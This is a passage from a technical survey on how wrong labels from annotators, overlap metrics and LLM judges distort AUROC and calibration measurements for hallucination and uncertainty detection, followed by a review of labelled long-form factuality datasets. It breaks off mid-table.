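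Human annotators still make errors after training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to compare answers with a source text, sentence by sentence. The source texts averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

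A second opinion therefore helps, but less than it would if people made mistakes independently. With two possible labels and two annotators who are each right 77% of the time, labels on which they agree would be right with probability

$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 0.92$$

The annotators had four labels to choose from, which would make independent mistakes even less likely to match. The lower figure of 89% suggests that some sentences mislead several people in the same way. For the first part of the dataset, the researchers started with two annotators and added up to four more if the first two disagreed. This catches mistakes only when the first two annotators give different labels. A language model labelling the same answers matched the final human labels 74.9% of the time.

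### When experts check research reports

Experts can do even worse when claims are hard to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on research reports that AI agents had written after searching the literature. Each expert proposed six research questions in a field where they had published peer-reviewed work as first author, then labelled sentences from the three resulting reports they felt most confident about.

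A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The final test set contains 143 of them. In 120, the researchers had altered a real sentence to introduce an error, such as a false citation, reversed cause and effect, or an overly broad conclusion. The other 23 made narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment.

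Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Marking every sentence unsupported would have scored 84%. Even if the experts got every supported sentence wrong, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. A subject expert's label therefore can't serve as ground truth without further checks. The result doesn't give the experts' error rate on ordinary sentences, because the researchers designed the errors to resemble real ones and most of the test sentences were false.

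Huang and colleagues therefore let later evidence change the labels. Each label has a written justification. When a new AI agent disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict and evidence. An auditor, who may be an expert or another agent, compares the two justifications and changes the label if the new justification is stronger. The researchers score the agent only after this audit, using the revised labels.

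They tried this with experts as auditors and three increasingly capable agents. Accuracy on the test sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first agent, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. On 22.4% of the sentences in the first audit, experts corrected their mistake after seeing a correct verdict from the agent. A wrong verdict led them to abandon a correct label on only 2.8%. The experts never corrected a mistake when the agent was wrong too, so the improvement doesn't seem to come simply from looking at a sentence again.

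The audits also took less time than the initial labelling, about a third of the experts' time on the test set, because experts only had to return to disputed sentences. Checking three-quarters of the disputes would have given almost the same final accuracy, 89.5%. Repeated audits would not catch a mistake that the expert and every agent share, however.

The revised labels are a hard test for automatic judges. The next table combines the two unsupported categories, "contradictory" and "inconclusive". The values in its last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

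| Judge | Accuracy | Supported sentences rejected | Unsupported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 53% | 63% | 23% |
| SAFE | 56% | 59% | 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 1% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83% | 12% | 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 8% | 20% |

VeriScore and SAFE read short search snippets, which rarely contain enough to confirm a technical sentence, so they reject most supported sentences. GPT-Researcher, an agent built to write reports, is more accurate than either but accepts nearly four times as many unsupported sentences as SAFE. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. The comparison may favour it, because two of the three agents whose objections changed the labels were versions of DeepFact-Eval. Its advantage over SAFE comes from rejecting fewer supported sentences. With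 GPT-5, it accepts about a fifth of the unsupported ones, the same share as SAFE.

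## How do wrong labels distort measured calibration and ranking?

How much an automatic judge's mistakes distort a test depends on which claims it gets wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, they are label noise, which lowers the measured AUROC of every useful method but does not change their expected ranking. If the errors correlate with the confidence score because both depend on something else, such as text length, the judge and the score have a shared bias, which can make a useless method look like the best one.

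### Random errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true and false claims, and the labeller flips each label with probability $p$, regardless of the claim's confidence. The AUROC compares a random claim labelled true with a random claim labelled false. Each label can be right, with probability $1-p$, or wrong, with probability $p$, so there are four kinds of pair. Let $A$ be the AUROC that correct labels would give.

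| Claim labelled true is really | Claim labelled false is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the claim labelled true has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | $(1-p)^2$ | $A$ |
| True | True | $p(1-p)$ | 0.5 |
| False | False | $p(1-p)$ | 0.5 |
| False | True | $p^2$ | $1-A$ |

Adding up the four rows gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-p)^2A + p(1-p) + p^2(1-A) = A(1-2p) + p$$

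With 10% of the labels flipped, a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 gets 0.78, and one with 0.70 gets 0.66. The better method loses more, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12.

Long answers rarely contain equal numbers of true and false claims. For the general case, let $a$ be the share of claims labelled true that are really false, and $b$ the share of claims labelled false that are really true. A pair is then the right way round with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ and reversed with probability $ab$. All other pairs contribute 0.5 on average. Since $(1-a)(1-b) - ab = 1-a-b$,

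$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(1 - a - b)$$

Wrong labels multiply AUROC's distance from 0.5 by $1-a-b$, where $a$ is the share of claims labelled true that are actually false, and $b$ is the share of claims labelled false that are actually true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true and the labeller flips 10% of the labels in each group at random. Then 810 true claims and 10 false ones are labelled true, and 90 true claims and 90 false ones are labelled false. So $a$ is only about 0.01, but $b$ is 0.5, and the distance from 0.5 shrinks by about half. A method with a true AUROC of 0.85 gets 0.67, and one with 0.70 gets 0.60. The same error rate does far more harm here than it would if true and false claims were equally common, because true claims make up half of those labelled false instead of a tenth.

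The formula also works when a labeller makes one kind of error more often than the other. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore and found that about 3% of the claims it accepted and 35% of those it rejected had the wrong label. If those errors were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.72.

### What the published derivations assume

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula with $p$. The formula requires the two classes to be equally large, but the paper states this condition only in an appendix. For the 900 true and 100 false claims, the formula gives 0.78 instead of 0.67.

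Amit and colleagues start from a fixed number of errors $e$ among $N$ labels, again with equal classes, and find an expected shift of

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A-1|$$

When 10% of labels are wrong, measured AUROC falls by 0.07 for a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 and by 0.04 for one at 0.70. A perfect method would get 0.90, while a method that guesses would stay at 0.5. Amit and colleagues call noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it lowers the scores of better methods more. The derivation adds up the effects of individual flipped labels, and simulations with 5%, 10% and 20% noise matched it.

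They also work out the worst case, in which the errors fall on the claims that affect the AUROC most. With equal numbers of true and false claims, $e$ errors in $N$ labels can move the AUROC by at most about $2e/N$, or 0.02 for ten errors in 1,000 labels. The limit is much higher when few claims are false. In the earlier example of 900 true and 100 false claims, if the labeller marks just the ten true claims with the highest confidence as false, an AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.77, even though 99% of the labels are right.

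The derivation by Santilli and colleagues covers unequal classes and leads to the formula with $a$ and $b$. It assumes that no two outputs have exactly the same confidence and that, among outputs that are really right and among those that are really wrong, the labeller's errors don't depend on confidence. They call $a$, the share of wrong outputs among those labelled correct, the "false positive rate", but that term usually means the share of wrong outputs that the labeller labels correct.

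In their main text, they call the AUROC under such errors "noisy but unbiased", which is misleading because more data doesn't bring it back to the true value. They mention in the same passage that scores drift towards 0.5, and in the appendix they call the estimate biased in that direction. The better method still has the higher expected AUROC if $1-a-b$ is positive and the methods' scores are unrelated to the errors, because this factor is then the same for every method. Machine learning researchers rely on the same property in training. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), work from 2015 showed that optimising the AUROC on corrupted labels leads to the same best scorer as optimising it on clean ones.

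When the gap between two methods shrinks from 0.15 to 0.07, chance differences between samples of claims can more easily hide or reverse the expected order, so a test needs more claims to tell the methods apart.

Wrong labels also distort within-answer AUROC, because its average should exclude answers whose claims are all true. If such an answer has ten claims and the labeller flips 10% of labels at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one claim is labelled false. The answer then enters the average with an expected AUROC of 0.5, because the claims labelled false are just as true as the others. More accurate models produce more of these answers.

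### Random errors make calibrated models look overconfident

Noise affects calibration through the measured accuracy of each bin. If a share $q$ of the claims in a bin is true, the labeller accepts the true claims it doesn't flip and the false ones it does:

$$q_{\text{noisy}} = q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q(1-2p) + p$$

Label noise can distort measured calibration whatever the balance between true and false claims. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, claims that are right 95% of the time appear to be right 86% of the time. A model that gives these claims a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but looks overconfident by 0.09, while a model that gives them 0.86 looks perfectly calibrated even though it is underconfident.

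Unlike the order of AUROC values, the order of ECE values can therefore reverse even when the errors are completely random. Suppose half of the claims are right 95% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. One model gives the two groups confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, and another gives them 0.86 and 0.66:

| Model | True ECE | Measured ECE | True Brier score | Measured Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
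| Calibrated (0.95 and 0.70) | 0 | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.177 |
| Underconfident (0.86 and 0.66) | 0.065 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.172 |

Both measures score the underconfident model better than the calibrated one. AUROC doesn't reveal this error because the two models rank the claims identically. Rescaling confidence to match these labels also turns the calibrated model into the underconfident one.

A labeller that mostly errs by rejecting true claims distorts measured calibration more. VeriScore is estimated to reject 32% of supported claims and accept 3% of unsupported ones. At those rates, claims that are right 95% of the time would appear right only 65% of the time. Reports that a model is overconfident are therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also report how often their labeller rejects true claims. Reports of underconfidence are more trustworthy at high confidence, because these errors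 make a model look overconfident.

### How a shared bias can put a useless method first

Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, half short and half long, and exactly half of each kind are right. A confidence score that looks only at length, preferring short answers, is useless here and has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose that the labeller wrongly rejects 60% of the right answers that are long, and makes no other mistakes:

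| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, labelled right | 250 | 100 |
| Right, labelled wrong | 0 | 150 |
| Wrong, labelled wrong | 250 | 250 |

Most answers labelled right are now short and most labelled wrong are long, so the AUROC of the length score rises to 0.66. A better method, with a true AUROC of 0.70 and no connection to length, drops to 0.65 because the label errors are noise for that method. The useless length score therefore ranks higher, even though 85% of the labels are correct. A larger test wouldn't help, since it would only measure the wrong order more precisely.

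Labelling errors can also make a method look worse than it is. The measured AUROC is too low if the labeller tends to accept wrong answers that have low confidence, or to reject right answers that have high confidence. It is too high if the labeller tends to accept high-confidence wrong answers or reject low-confidence right ones. Santilli and colleagues prove this for any feature that affects both the labeller's errors and the confidence score. They mention rare words as another possible example. A model may give an unfamiliar word a low probability, and a labeller that counts shared words may not recognise it as correct.

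### Word overlap and the length of the answer

ROUGE-L can label a correct answer wrong because it is longer than the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" scores 1. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the shared word appears once in each text and so accounts for two of their seven words, which gives a score of 2/7, or about 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.3, the labeller marks this answer wrong. The full sentence also has a lower probability than the single word, so it gets a low confidence. The test then counts low confidence in a correct answer as a success for the confidence score.

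To find out how common such effects are, Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven labellers, using four question datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters each. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the answers were often longer than the references. To check the labellers, they had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

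Several confidence methods were correlated with answer length, and so were the labellers based on shared words or on the similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). Scores based only on answer length did well with these labellers but came last with language-model judges. The judges also agreed best with the human labels, and their scores didn't visibly depend on length. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained predictors changed most in relative performance from labeller to labeller. A predictor trained on one labeller's output may learn that labeller's mistakes, which would give it an advantage in a test with the same labels.

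One version of ROUGE-L avoids depending on length by counting only how much of the reference appears in the answer. But it would accept a list of guesses such as "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra", and it agreed with the human labels less than the language-model judges did.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice can change a result. It compares ROUGE-L labels with labels from GPT-4o mini for the same answers and confidence scores. These are the AUROC values for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions:

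| Confidence method | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity falls from third to last. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31%.

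Random errors can't explain these results. ROUGE-L is the less accurate labeller, so if its errors were random, it should have given lower AUROC values than the judge, but it gave higher values for every method in the table. But the pattern varies between models. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity had nearly the same AUROC with both labellers, 0.709 and 0.700.

The researchers also gave the models five example answers in the expected format. For Llama, this reduced eRank's average gap between the two labellers from 0.13 to 0.03. Because the examples make the answers look more like the references, the smaller gap supports the explanation that format and length cause much of the distortion. For Mistral's perplexity, though, the average gap remained about 0.16 even with examples.

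People judged 200 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini (kappa 0.72) far more than with ROUGE-L (0.14). But the researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE-L disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably agree with people more on ordinary answers.

Length can also be a real sign of error, since a model that doesn't know the answer may write more. Removing the effect of length from a confidence score therefore wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple length-based scores can match or beat semantic entropy, but such scores came last in Santilli and colleagues' tests with language-model judges. Whether length predicts errors seems to depend on the questions, the models and the prompt, so researchers have to test it using labels that aren't biased by length.

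### Choosing a labeller can change the winner

If different labellers produce different rankings, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing the labeller that suits it. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far this can go. As a reference, they ranked 14 methods by their average AUROC over several language-model judges. Then, for each method, they looked for the labeller and settings that improved its rank most. The table shows how often some of the methods reached the top three:

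| Confidence method | Average over judges | Most favourable labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example when a researcher tries two thresholds and keeps the one with clearer results. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found in their own tests that a widely used implementation of two overlap formulas gives a score of zero when either text has fewer than two words (for ROUGE-2) or four words (for BLEU). Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words, so labelling with these formulas can mark correct answers as wrong because of length alone.

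Labels from language-model judges can also vary with the prompt, the model, or between runs of the same judge. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC reached 0.04, so two methods that differ by 0.05 could easily swap ranks. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC with each of several judges and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

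Averaging AUROC across judges makes the result steadier and leaves researchers less room to choose a judge that favours their method, but wrong labels still pull the average towards 0.5. If each of three judges flips 10% of the labels in a balanced test, a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.78 under every judge, so the average is also 0.78. Taking a majority vote on each label first would lower the error rate to 2.8% if the judges' errors were independent, and the AUROC would be 0.83.

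Real judges don't err independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A panel of strong judges may therefore share many mistakes that neither averaging nor voting removes.

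### The best methods are misjudged most

Comparing automatic labels with human judgements would reveal at least some of these problems, but few researchers do it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main archive of computational linguistics. It found that 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of those compared the labels with human judgements. Language models were the most common labellers, used in 26 papers, while 19 papers used formulas based on word overlap.

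Ilia and Aziz then tested how the measured performance of seven confidence methods changes when automatic labels replace human ones. They used questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions, and answers from four small models. This gave 12 combinations of model and question type, with 100 answers each. They sorted the automatic labellers by F1 against the human labels into good (above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) and bad (below 0.3). The table shows their published AUROC values, averaged over the combinations, for the methods that were best and worst under the human labels. One combination had no medium labellers.

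| Labels | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good labellers | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Medium labellers | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Bad labellers | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Part of this pattern would appear with any imperfect labels. Random label errors lower a high AUROC more than one near 0.5. The best method was also chosen using the human labels, so it probably had some luck on those 100 answers and would tend to fall with other labels. Neither effect easily explains why the worst method's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.70, because random errors move the expected AUROC towards 0.5. The bad labellers' errors must often have been correlated with the confidence scores. On TriviaQA answers by Qwen2.5 7B, for example, entropy had the lowest AUROC of the seven methods with human labels, at 0.67, but averaged 0.96 with bad labellers.

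Even a good labeller can give a misleading ranking of uncertainty methods. Labellers with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking. F1 depends on how many errors a labeller makes, but not on whether those errors fall on high-confidence or low-confidence answers. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend also checking how closely the ranking from automatic labels matches the ranking from human labels. They found that even a small number of human labels can separate good labellers from bad ones.

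Their results also show that ROUGE-L can label well with a lower threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, it was a labeller of medium quality with a threshold of 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.1 it was among the best three, along with two language models. The lower threshold would accept "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which scores 0.29, and still reject the same sentence with "Sydney". This works because the reference is short. But two long texts on the same subject share enough common words to pass a threshold of 0.1 even if the facts are wrong.

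### When the same model supplies the confidence and the labels

When researchers use the same model to score confidence and judge answers, the same errors can affect both the scores and the labels. Even a few such errors can change the result considerably. Suppose a model makes 700 true claims and 300 false ones. It repeats 60 of the false claims in every sample, so they get higher confidence scores than all other claims. A true claim scores higher than one of the other 240 false claims 85% of the time. The true AUROC is then 0.85 × 240/300, or 0.68. If the judge marks those 60 claims as true but labels everything else correctly, the measured AUROC is 0.86. Only 6% of the labels are wrong, but they raise the AUROC, whereas random errors at that rate would have lowered it.

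Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model in both roles, though they expect the effect to be limited because judges make relatively few such errors. This expectation is more plausible for their tests, where the judge only compares an answer with a reference, than for claims in long answers, where judges make more mistakes. A judge that reads a reliable source also relies less on its own memory. If Tolle's encyclopedia article gives 1934 as her birth year, a judge that has learned 1931 can still reject a claim that she was born in 1931.

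In Ilia and Aziz's study, Llama 3.1 8B was both a judge and one of the models that wrote the answers. When it judged its own TriviaQA answers, it was among the three labellers closest to the human labels. However, the wrong answers it accepted tended to be ones in which it had high confidence, measured by length-normalised probability, which makes that confidence score look better than it is. This pattern comes from a plot of at most 100 answers, so it is more a reason to check for the effect than a measurement of it.

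Using a different model as the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers replace the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever they matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Because the judges had no reference to consult, the results apply most directly to labellers that judge claims from memory. The study didn't measure the AUROC of confidence scores, but shared mistakes like these would inflate it if models make them confidently.

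### Which of these results apply to claims in long answers

All of these experiments used short or multiple-choice questions. Ilia and Aziz leave long answers to future work, and Santilli and colleagues chose questions with single answers because correctness is easier to define for them. The formulas for label noise apply unchanged to claims, since they involve only scores and labels. In most of the biographies discussed earlier, well over half of the claims were true, so a given rate of random errors causes a larger loss than in a balanced test.

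The specific failures of ROUGE-L matter less for long-form text, since most researchers label claims with a judge that reads evidence. But the finding that language-model judges are nearly independent of length doesn't apply either, because the judge in the short tests was given the right answer. A judge of claims has only the passages a search has found, and its errors depend on what is missing from them.

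Missing evidence could also bias labels and confidence scores in the same direction. If few of the sampled biographies mention Tolle's studies in Oslo, an agreement score gives the claim low confidence, and the judge labels it "not supported" because the encyclopedia article doesn't mention it either. The low score then counts as correct even though the claim is true. Because both the score and the label depend on how well known the fact is, this bias would favour methods that measure agreement over methods that ask the model directly.

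Wrong labels could also affect comparisons between versions of the agreement score. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the best version lowered a claim's confidence when the samples didn't mention it, and the labeller accepted a claim only if the subject's Wikipedia article directly supported it. Some of this version's advantage may be real, because models probably do invent details that appear in only one sample. The rest may come from true but obscure details that are missing from both the samples and the article. To separate the two, people would have to search for further evidence on the rejected claims and then recompute the AUROC.

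The problem of choosing a convenient labeller is probably worse for claims than for short answers, because the researcher chooses how to split the text and where to search as well as a formula or judge, a threshold and a prompt. Those extra choices were enough to move the AUROC for the passage about Tolle from 0.33 to 1.

Whether the best methods lose the most from wrong labels depends partly on arithmetic that also applies to claims. The reversals in Ilia and Aziz's results came mostly from labellers that nobody would use on claims, such as exact matching. With their good labellers, the best method lost only 0.04 on average, but those labellers had reference answers.

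Missing evidence inflates the AUROC of agreement scores when claims are pooled across biographies. Obscure people have shorter articles, so more of their true claims are labeled unsupported, and their generated biographies are less consistent, so those claims also get lower confidence. Computing the AUROC within each biography reduces this bias by holding the person constant, which isn't possible for short questions with only one claim per answer. The bias remains for obscure details about a famous person. Label noise can also mark a claim as false in a fully correct answer, and the AUROC then compares that claim with the others as if it were an error.

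## Which datasets supply reference labels for long answers?

Researchers can avoid labelling new answers by testing a confidence score on a dataset that has already been labelled and checked. Some datasets store model-written answers with labels from people or other models. Others pair prompts with known facts, so researchers can also use them to test newer models. With prompt collections such as LongFact and FactScore-STEM-Geo, every new answer still needs labels.

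### Stored answers labelled by people

WikiBio GPT-3 is one of the oldest of these datasets. For *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators graded all 1,908 sentences and found 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented.

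Two people graded 201 of the sentences. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.60 on the three grades and 0.75 when the researchers merged the two kinds of error. When the two disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher grade. This made the grading stricter for these sentences than for the other 1,707, because either annotator could lower the grade.

A label for a whole sentence doesn't show which detail is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores single facts, but it still used WikiBio GPT-3 two years later because its researchers knew of no other dataset designed for methods that compare samples. Testing the single-fact scores required new labels, which GPT-4o generated.

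FactualBio, introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), has human labels for single claims. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers judged each claim by hand and found 45 false. Results are imprecise with so few claims. An AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if the claims were independent, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.72 and 0.88.

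Other human-labelled datasets are larger but still small. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) has 678 claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. Min and colleagues had people check biographies that three models wrote of 183 people. The annotators saved time by starting from claims that a model had already extracted, but at $4 per biography, a full set of 549 would still cost about $2,200.

### What is lost when a model is retired

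With stored answers, researchers can compare methods on identical text, so no method benefits from being tested on easier biographies. But many confidence scores also need access to the model, either to generate more samples or to ask it questions about its claims.

Researchers can't put new questions to the model that wrote a dataset's answers if its owner has shut it down. OpenAI announced that text-davinci-003, which wrote the passages in WikiBio GPT-3, would no longer be available from January 4, 2024. Agreement scores can still use the 20 extra samples per passage that Manakul and colleagues drew for that dataset, but nobody can ask the model a new question. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed the GPT-4 version behind FactualBio for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

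Token probabilities weren't available for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, so the researchers had to leave out three methods on FactualBio, including the standard version of their own semantic entropy.

Using another model's probabilities instead works poorly. Manakul and colleagues had LLaMA 30B read GPT-3's passages and compute how surprising it found each token. They then compared these scores with the human grades, averaged over each passage. A higher correlation in this table means that more surprising passages contained more errors:

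| Score for the passage | GPT-3's own probabilities | LLaMA's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise over all tokens | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Surprise at the least likely token in each sentence | 0.58 | -0.23 |

With the second score, the passages to which LLaMA assigned the lowest probability tended to contain fewer errors. The researchers suggest that models differ in style, so a model can assign a low probability to a common word if it would typically phrase the sentence differently.

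Stored answers also preserve an old model's mistakes. In WikiBio GPT-3, 73% of the sentences contain an error, so a score that does well there may miss a current model's rarer and less obvious errors.

### Stored answers labelled by models

*MUCH* is far larger than the human-labelled datasets and includes token probabilities. Dentan and colleagues started with about 200 factual questions in each of English, French, Spanish and German. Each question came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer. Four small open models answered every question twice, with different amounts of randomness, which gave 6,448 answers.

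A simple program then split the answers at punctuation marks and common words such as "in" and "and". It would split Tolle's first sentence into pieces such as "in Bergen", "in 1931" and "and studied zoology". Each piece appears word for word in the answer, so its token probabilities are easy to find. But many pieces make no sense alone, so methods that compare meanings also need the surrounding words.

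GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled each piece separately, using the most relevant parts of the Wikipedia page. They had to mark unverifiable details as incorrect, as well as any details about the wrong person if the answer named one. A statement that the answering model didn't know the answer counted as correct.

Requiring the two models to agree on every piece left 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims, or 76% of the answers and 61% of the claims. To check the labels, two people annotated 511 claims from before the filtering and 865 from after it:

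| Labellers compared | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 1, because of the filter |
| The two people | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| GPT labels and each person | Not reported | 0.82 and 0.85 |

Dentan and colleagues conclude that the automatic labels agree with human judgements nearly as well as people agree with each other. But the kappas suggest that, even after filtering, the GPT labels differed from each person's about twice as often as the two people's labels differed from each other. The researchers report that many of the remaining disagreements arose because the Wikipedia page lacked the necessary information.

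PsiloQA covers 14 languages and labels errors in individual words rather than whole claims. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, had GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages. Twenty-four models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer, and marked the incorrect words. Labelling some 70,000 answers cost about $535.

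Unlike *MUCH*, PsiloQA doesn't require two labellers to agree. Its filters remove incomplete or subjective questions, refusals to answer and badly formatted labels. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's biases may affect both the questions and the labels, and suggest combining several models in future.

Three people also marked errors in 100 English answers. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of marks by dividing the number of characters marked in both by the number marked in either. The overlap averaged 0.77 between pairs of people and was 0.71 between GPT-4o's marks and the combined human marks.

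A classifier trained on PsiloQA did much better than three confidence scores based on token probabilities. On English answers, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the best of the three scores. This comparison favours the classifier, which reads the source passage and could have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's labels. But classifiers seem to learn more than those patterns from PsiloQA. On a separate English dataset labelled by humans, a classifier trained on PsiloQA's English answers had an overlap of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.40 for one trained on a smaller human-labelled dataset.

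Neither dataset contains very long answers. The average is 97 characters in *MUCH*, where the prompt asked for "very concise" answers, and 381 in the English part of PsiloQA. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) provides EnokiQA, a dataset of 3,990 labelled answers averaging 5,682 characters. One model extracted facts from the answers while keeping track of the words they came from, and another checked each fact against a full Wikipedia article.

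EnokiQA's labels are less reliable for exact words than for whole sentences. Two people marked errors in 100 answers, and their character-level agreement had a kappa of only 0.58. Measured against the final human marks, the automatic labels had an F1 of 0.87 for sentences but 0.57 for exact words. EnokiQA is therefore better for testing whether an uncertainty score identifies wrong sentences than whether it identifies the wrong words in them.

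### What agreement filtering removes

Dentan and colleagues removed disputed answers so that ambiguous claims and unreliable labels wouldn't bias later tests. But the filter also removes hard claims, which can raise the AUROC even if every label was already correct.

Filtering out disputed claims can even change which method scores higher. Suppose the labellers disagree about a fifth of the true claims and a fifth of the false ones. Method A has an AUROC of 0.85 on true-false pairs where both claims are undisputed (64% of pairs), 0.725 where one is disputed (32%) and 0.60 where both are (4%), so its overall AUROC is 0.80. Method B has 0.82 on all three kinds of pair, so it is better overall. After the filter removes the disputed claims, A scores higher, with 0.85 against 0.82.

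Claim-conditioned probability, the best method on *MUCH*, had an AUROC of 0.77 there, while Fan and colleagues found 0.65 for it on biographies. Filtering may explain part of this difference, but the models and answer lengths also differ. To measure the filter's effect, researchers would have to label some of the removed answers and test the same methods on them.

Removing a whole answer because of one disputed claim also becomes impractical as answers get longer. The filter removed 24% of the original answers, which averaged 5.3 claims. FActScore splits a biography into roughly 30 claims. If each claim carries the same risk of a dispute, the filter would keep only about a fifth of answers that long.

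*SeSE* (2025) uses two models to label each claim. When the models disagree, it keeps the claim and has people decide the label. The resulting datasets contain 7,407 claims from answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Having people label only the disputed claims uses their time well, but errors go unnoticed when both models give a claim the same wrong label.

### Prompts built around known facts

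*UNCLE* starts with facts rather than answers, and takes them from Wikidata, a database that records details such as a film's running time or a company's founder. The dataset covers 1,066 subjects: people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. For each subject, the researchers selected "key aspects", which are properties common in its category, and removed unimportant ones such as database identifiers.

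Each long prompt lists the aspects that the answer should cover. One asks for a paragraph introducing the film *V for Vendetta*, including its running time, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each of these six aspects has its own short question and reference answer, such as 132 minutes for the running time. The dataset has 3,932 long prompts and more than 20,000 short questions. Because the reference answers are tied to the prompts, researchers can also use them to grade models that didn't exist in 2025.

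The test checks whether a model says it is unsure about the facts it doesn't know. The model answers each short question five times, and a fact counts as unknown to that model if all five answers are wrong, and as known otherwise. The model then answers the long prompt, with an instruction to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o compares this long answer with the reference answers and labels each aspect as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

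Suppose the model knows 70 of 100 aspects and the results are as follows:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 known aspects | 60 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 unknown aspects | 3 | 24 | 3 |

Because a model is either certain or uncertain about each aspect and gives no number, *UNCLE* uses five measures of its own instead of the AUROC and ECE:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
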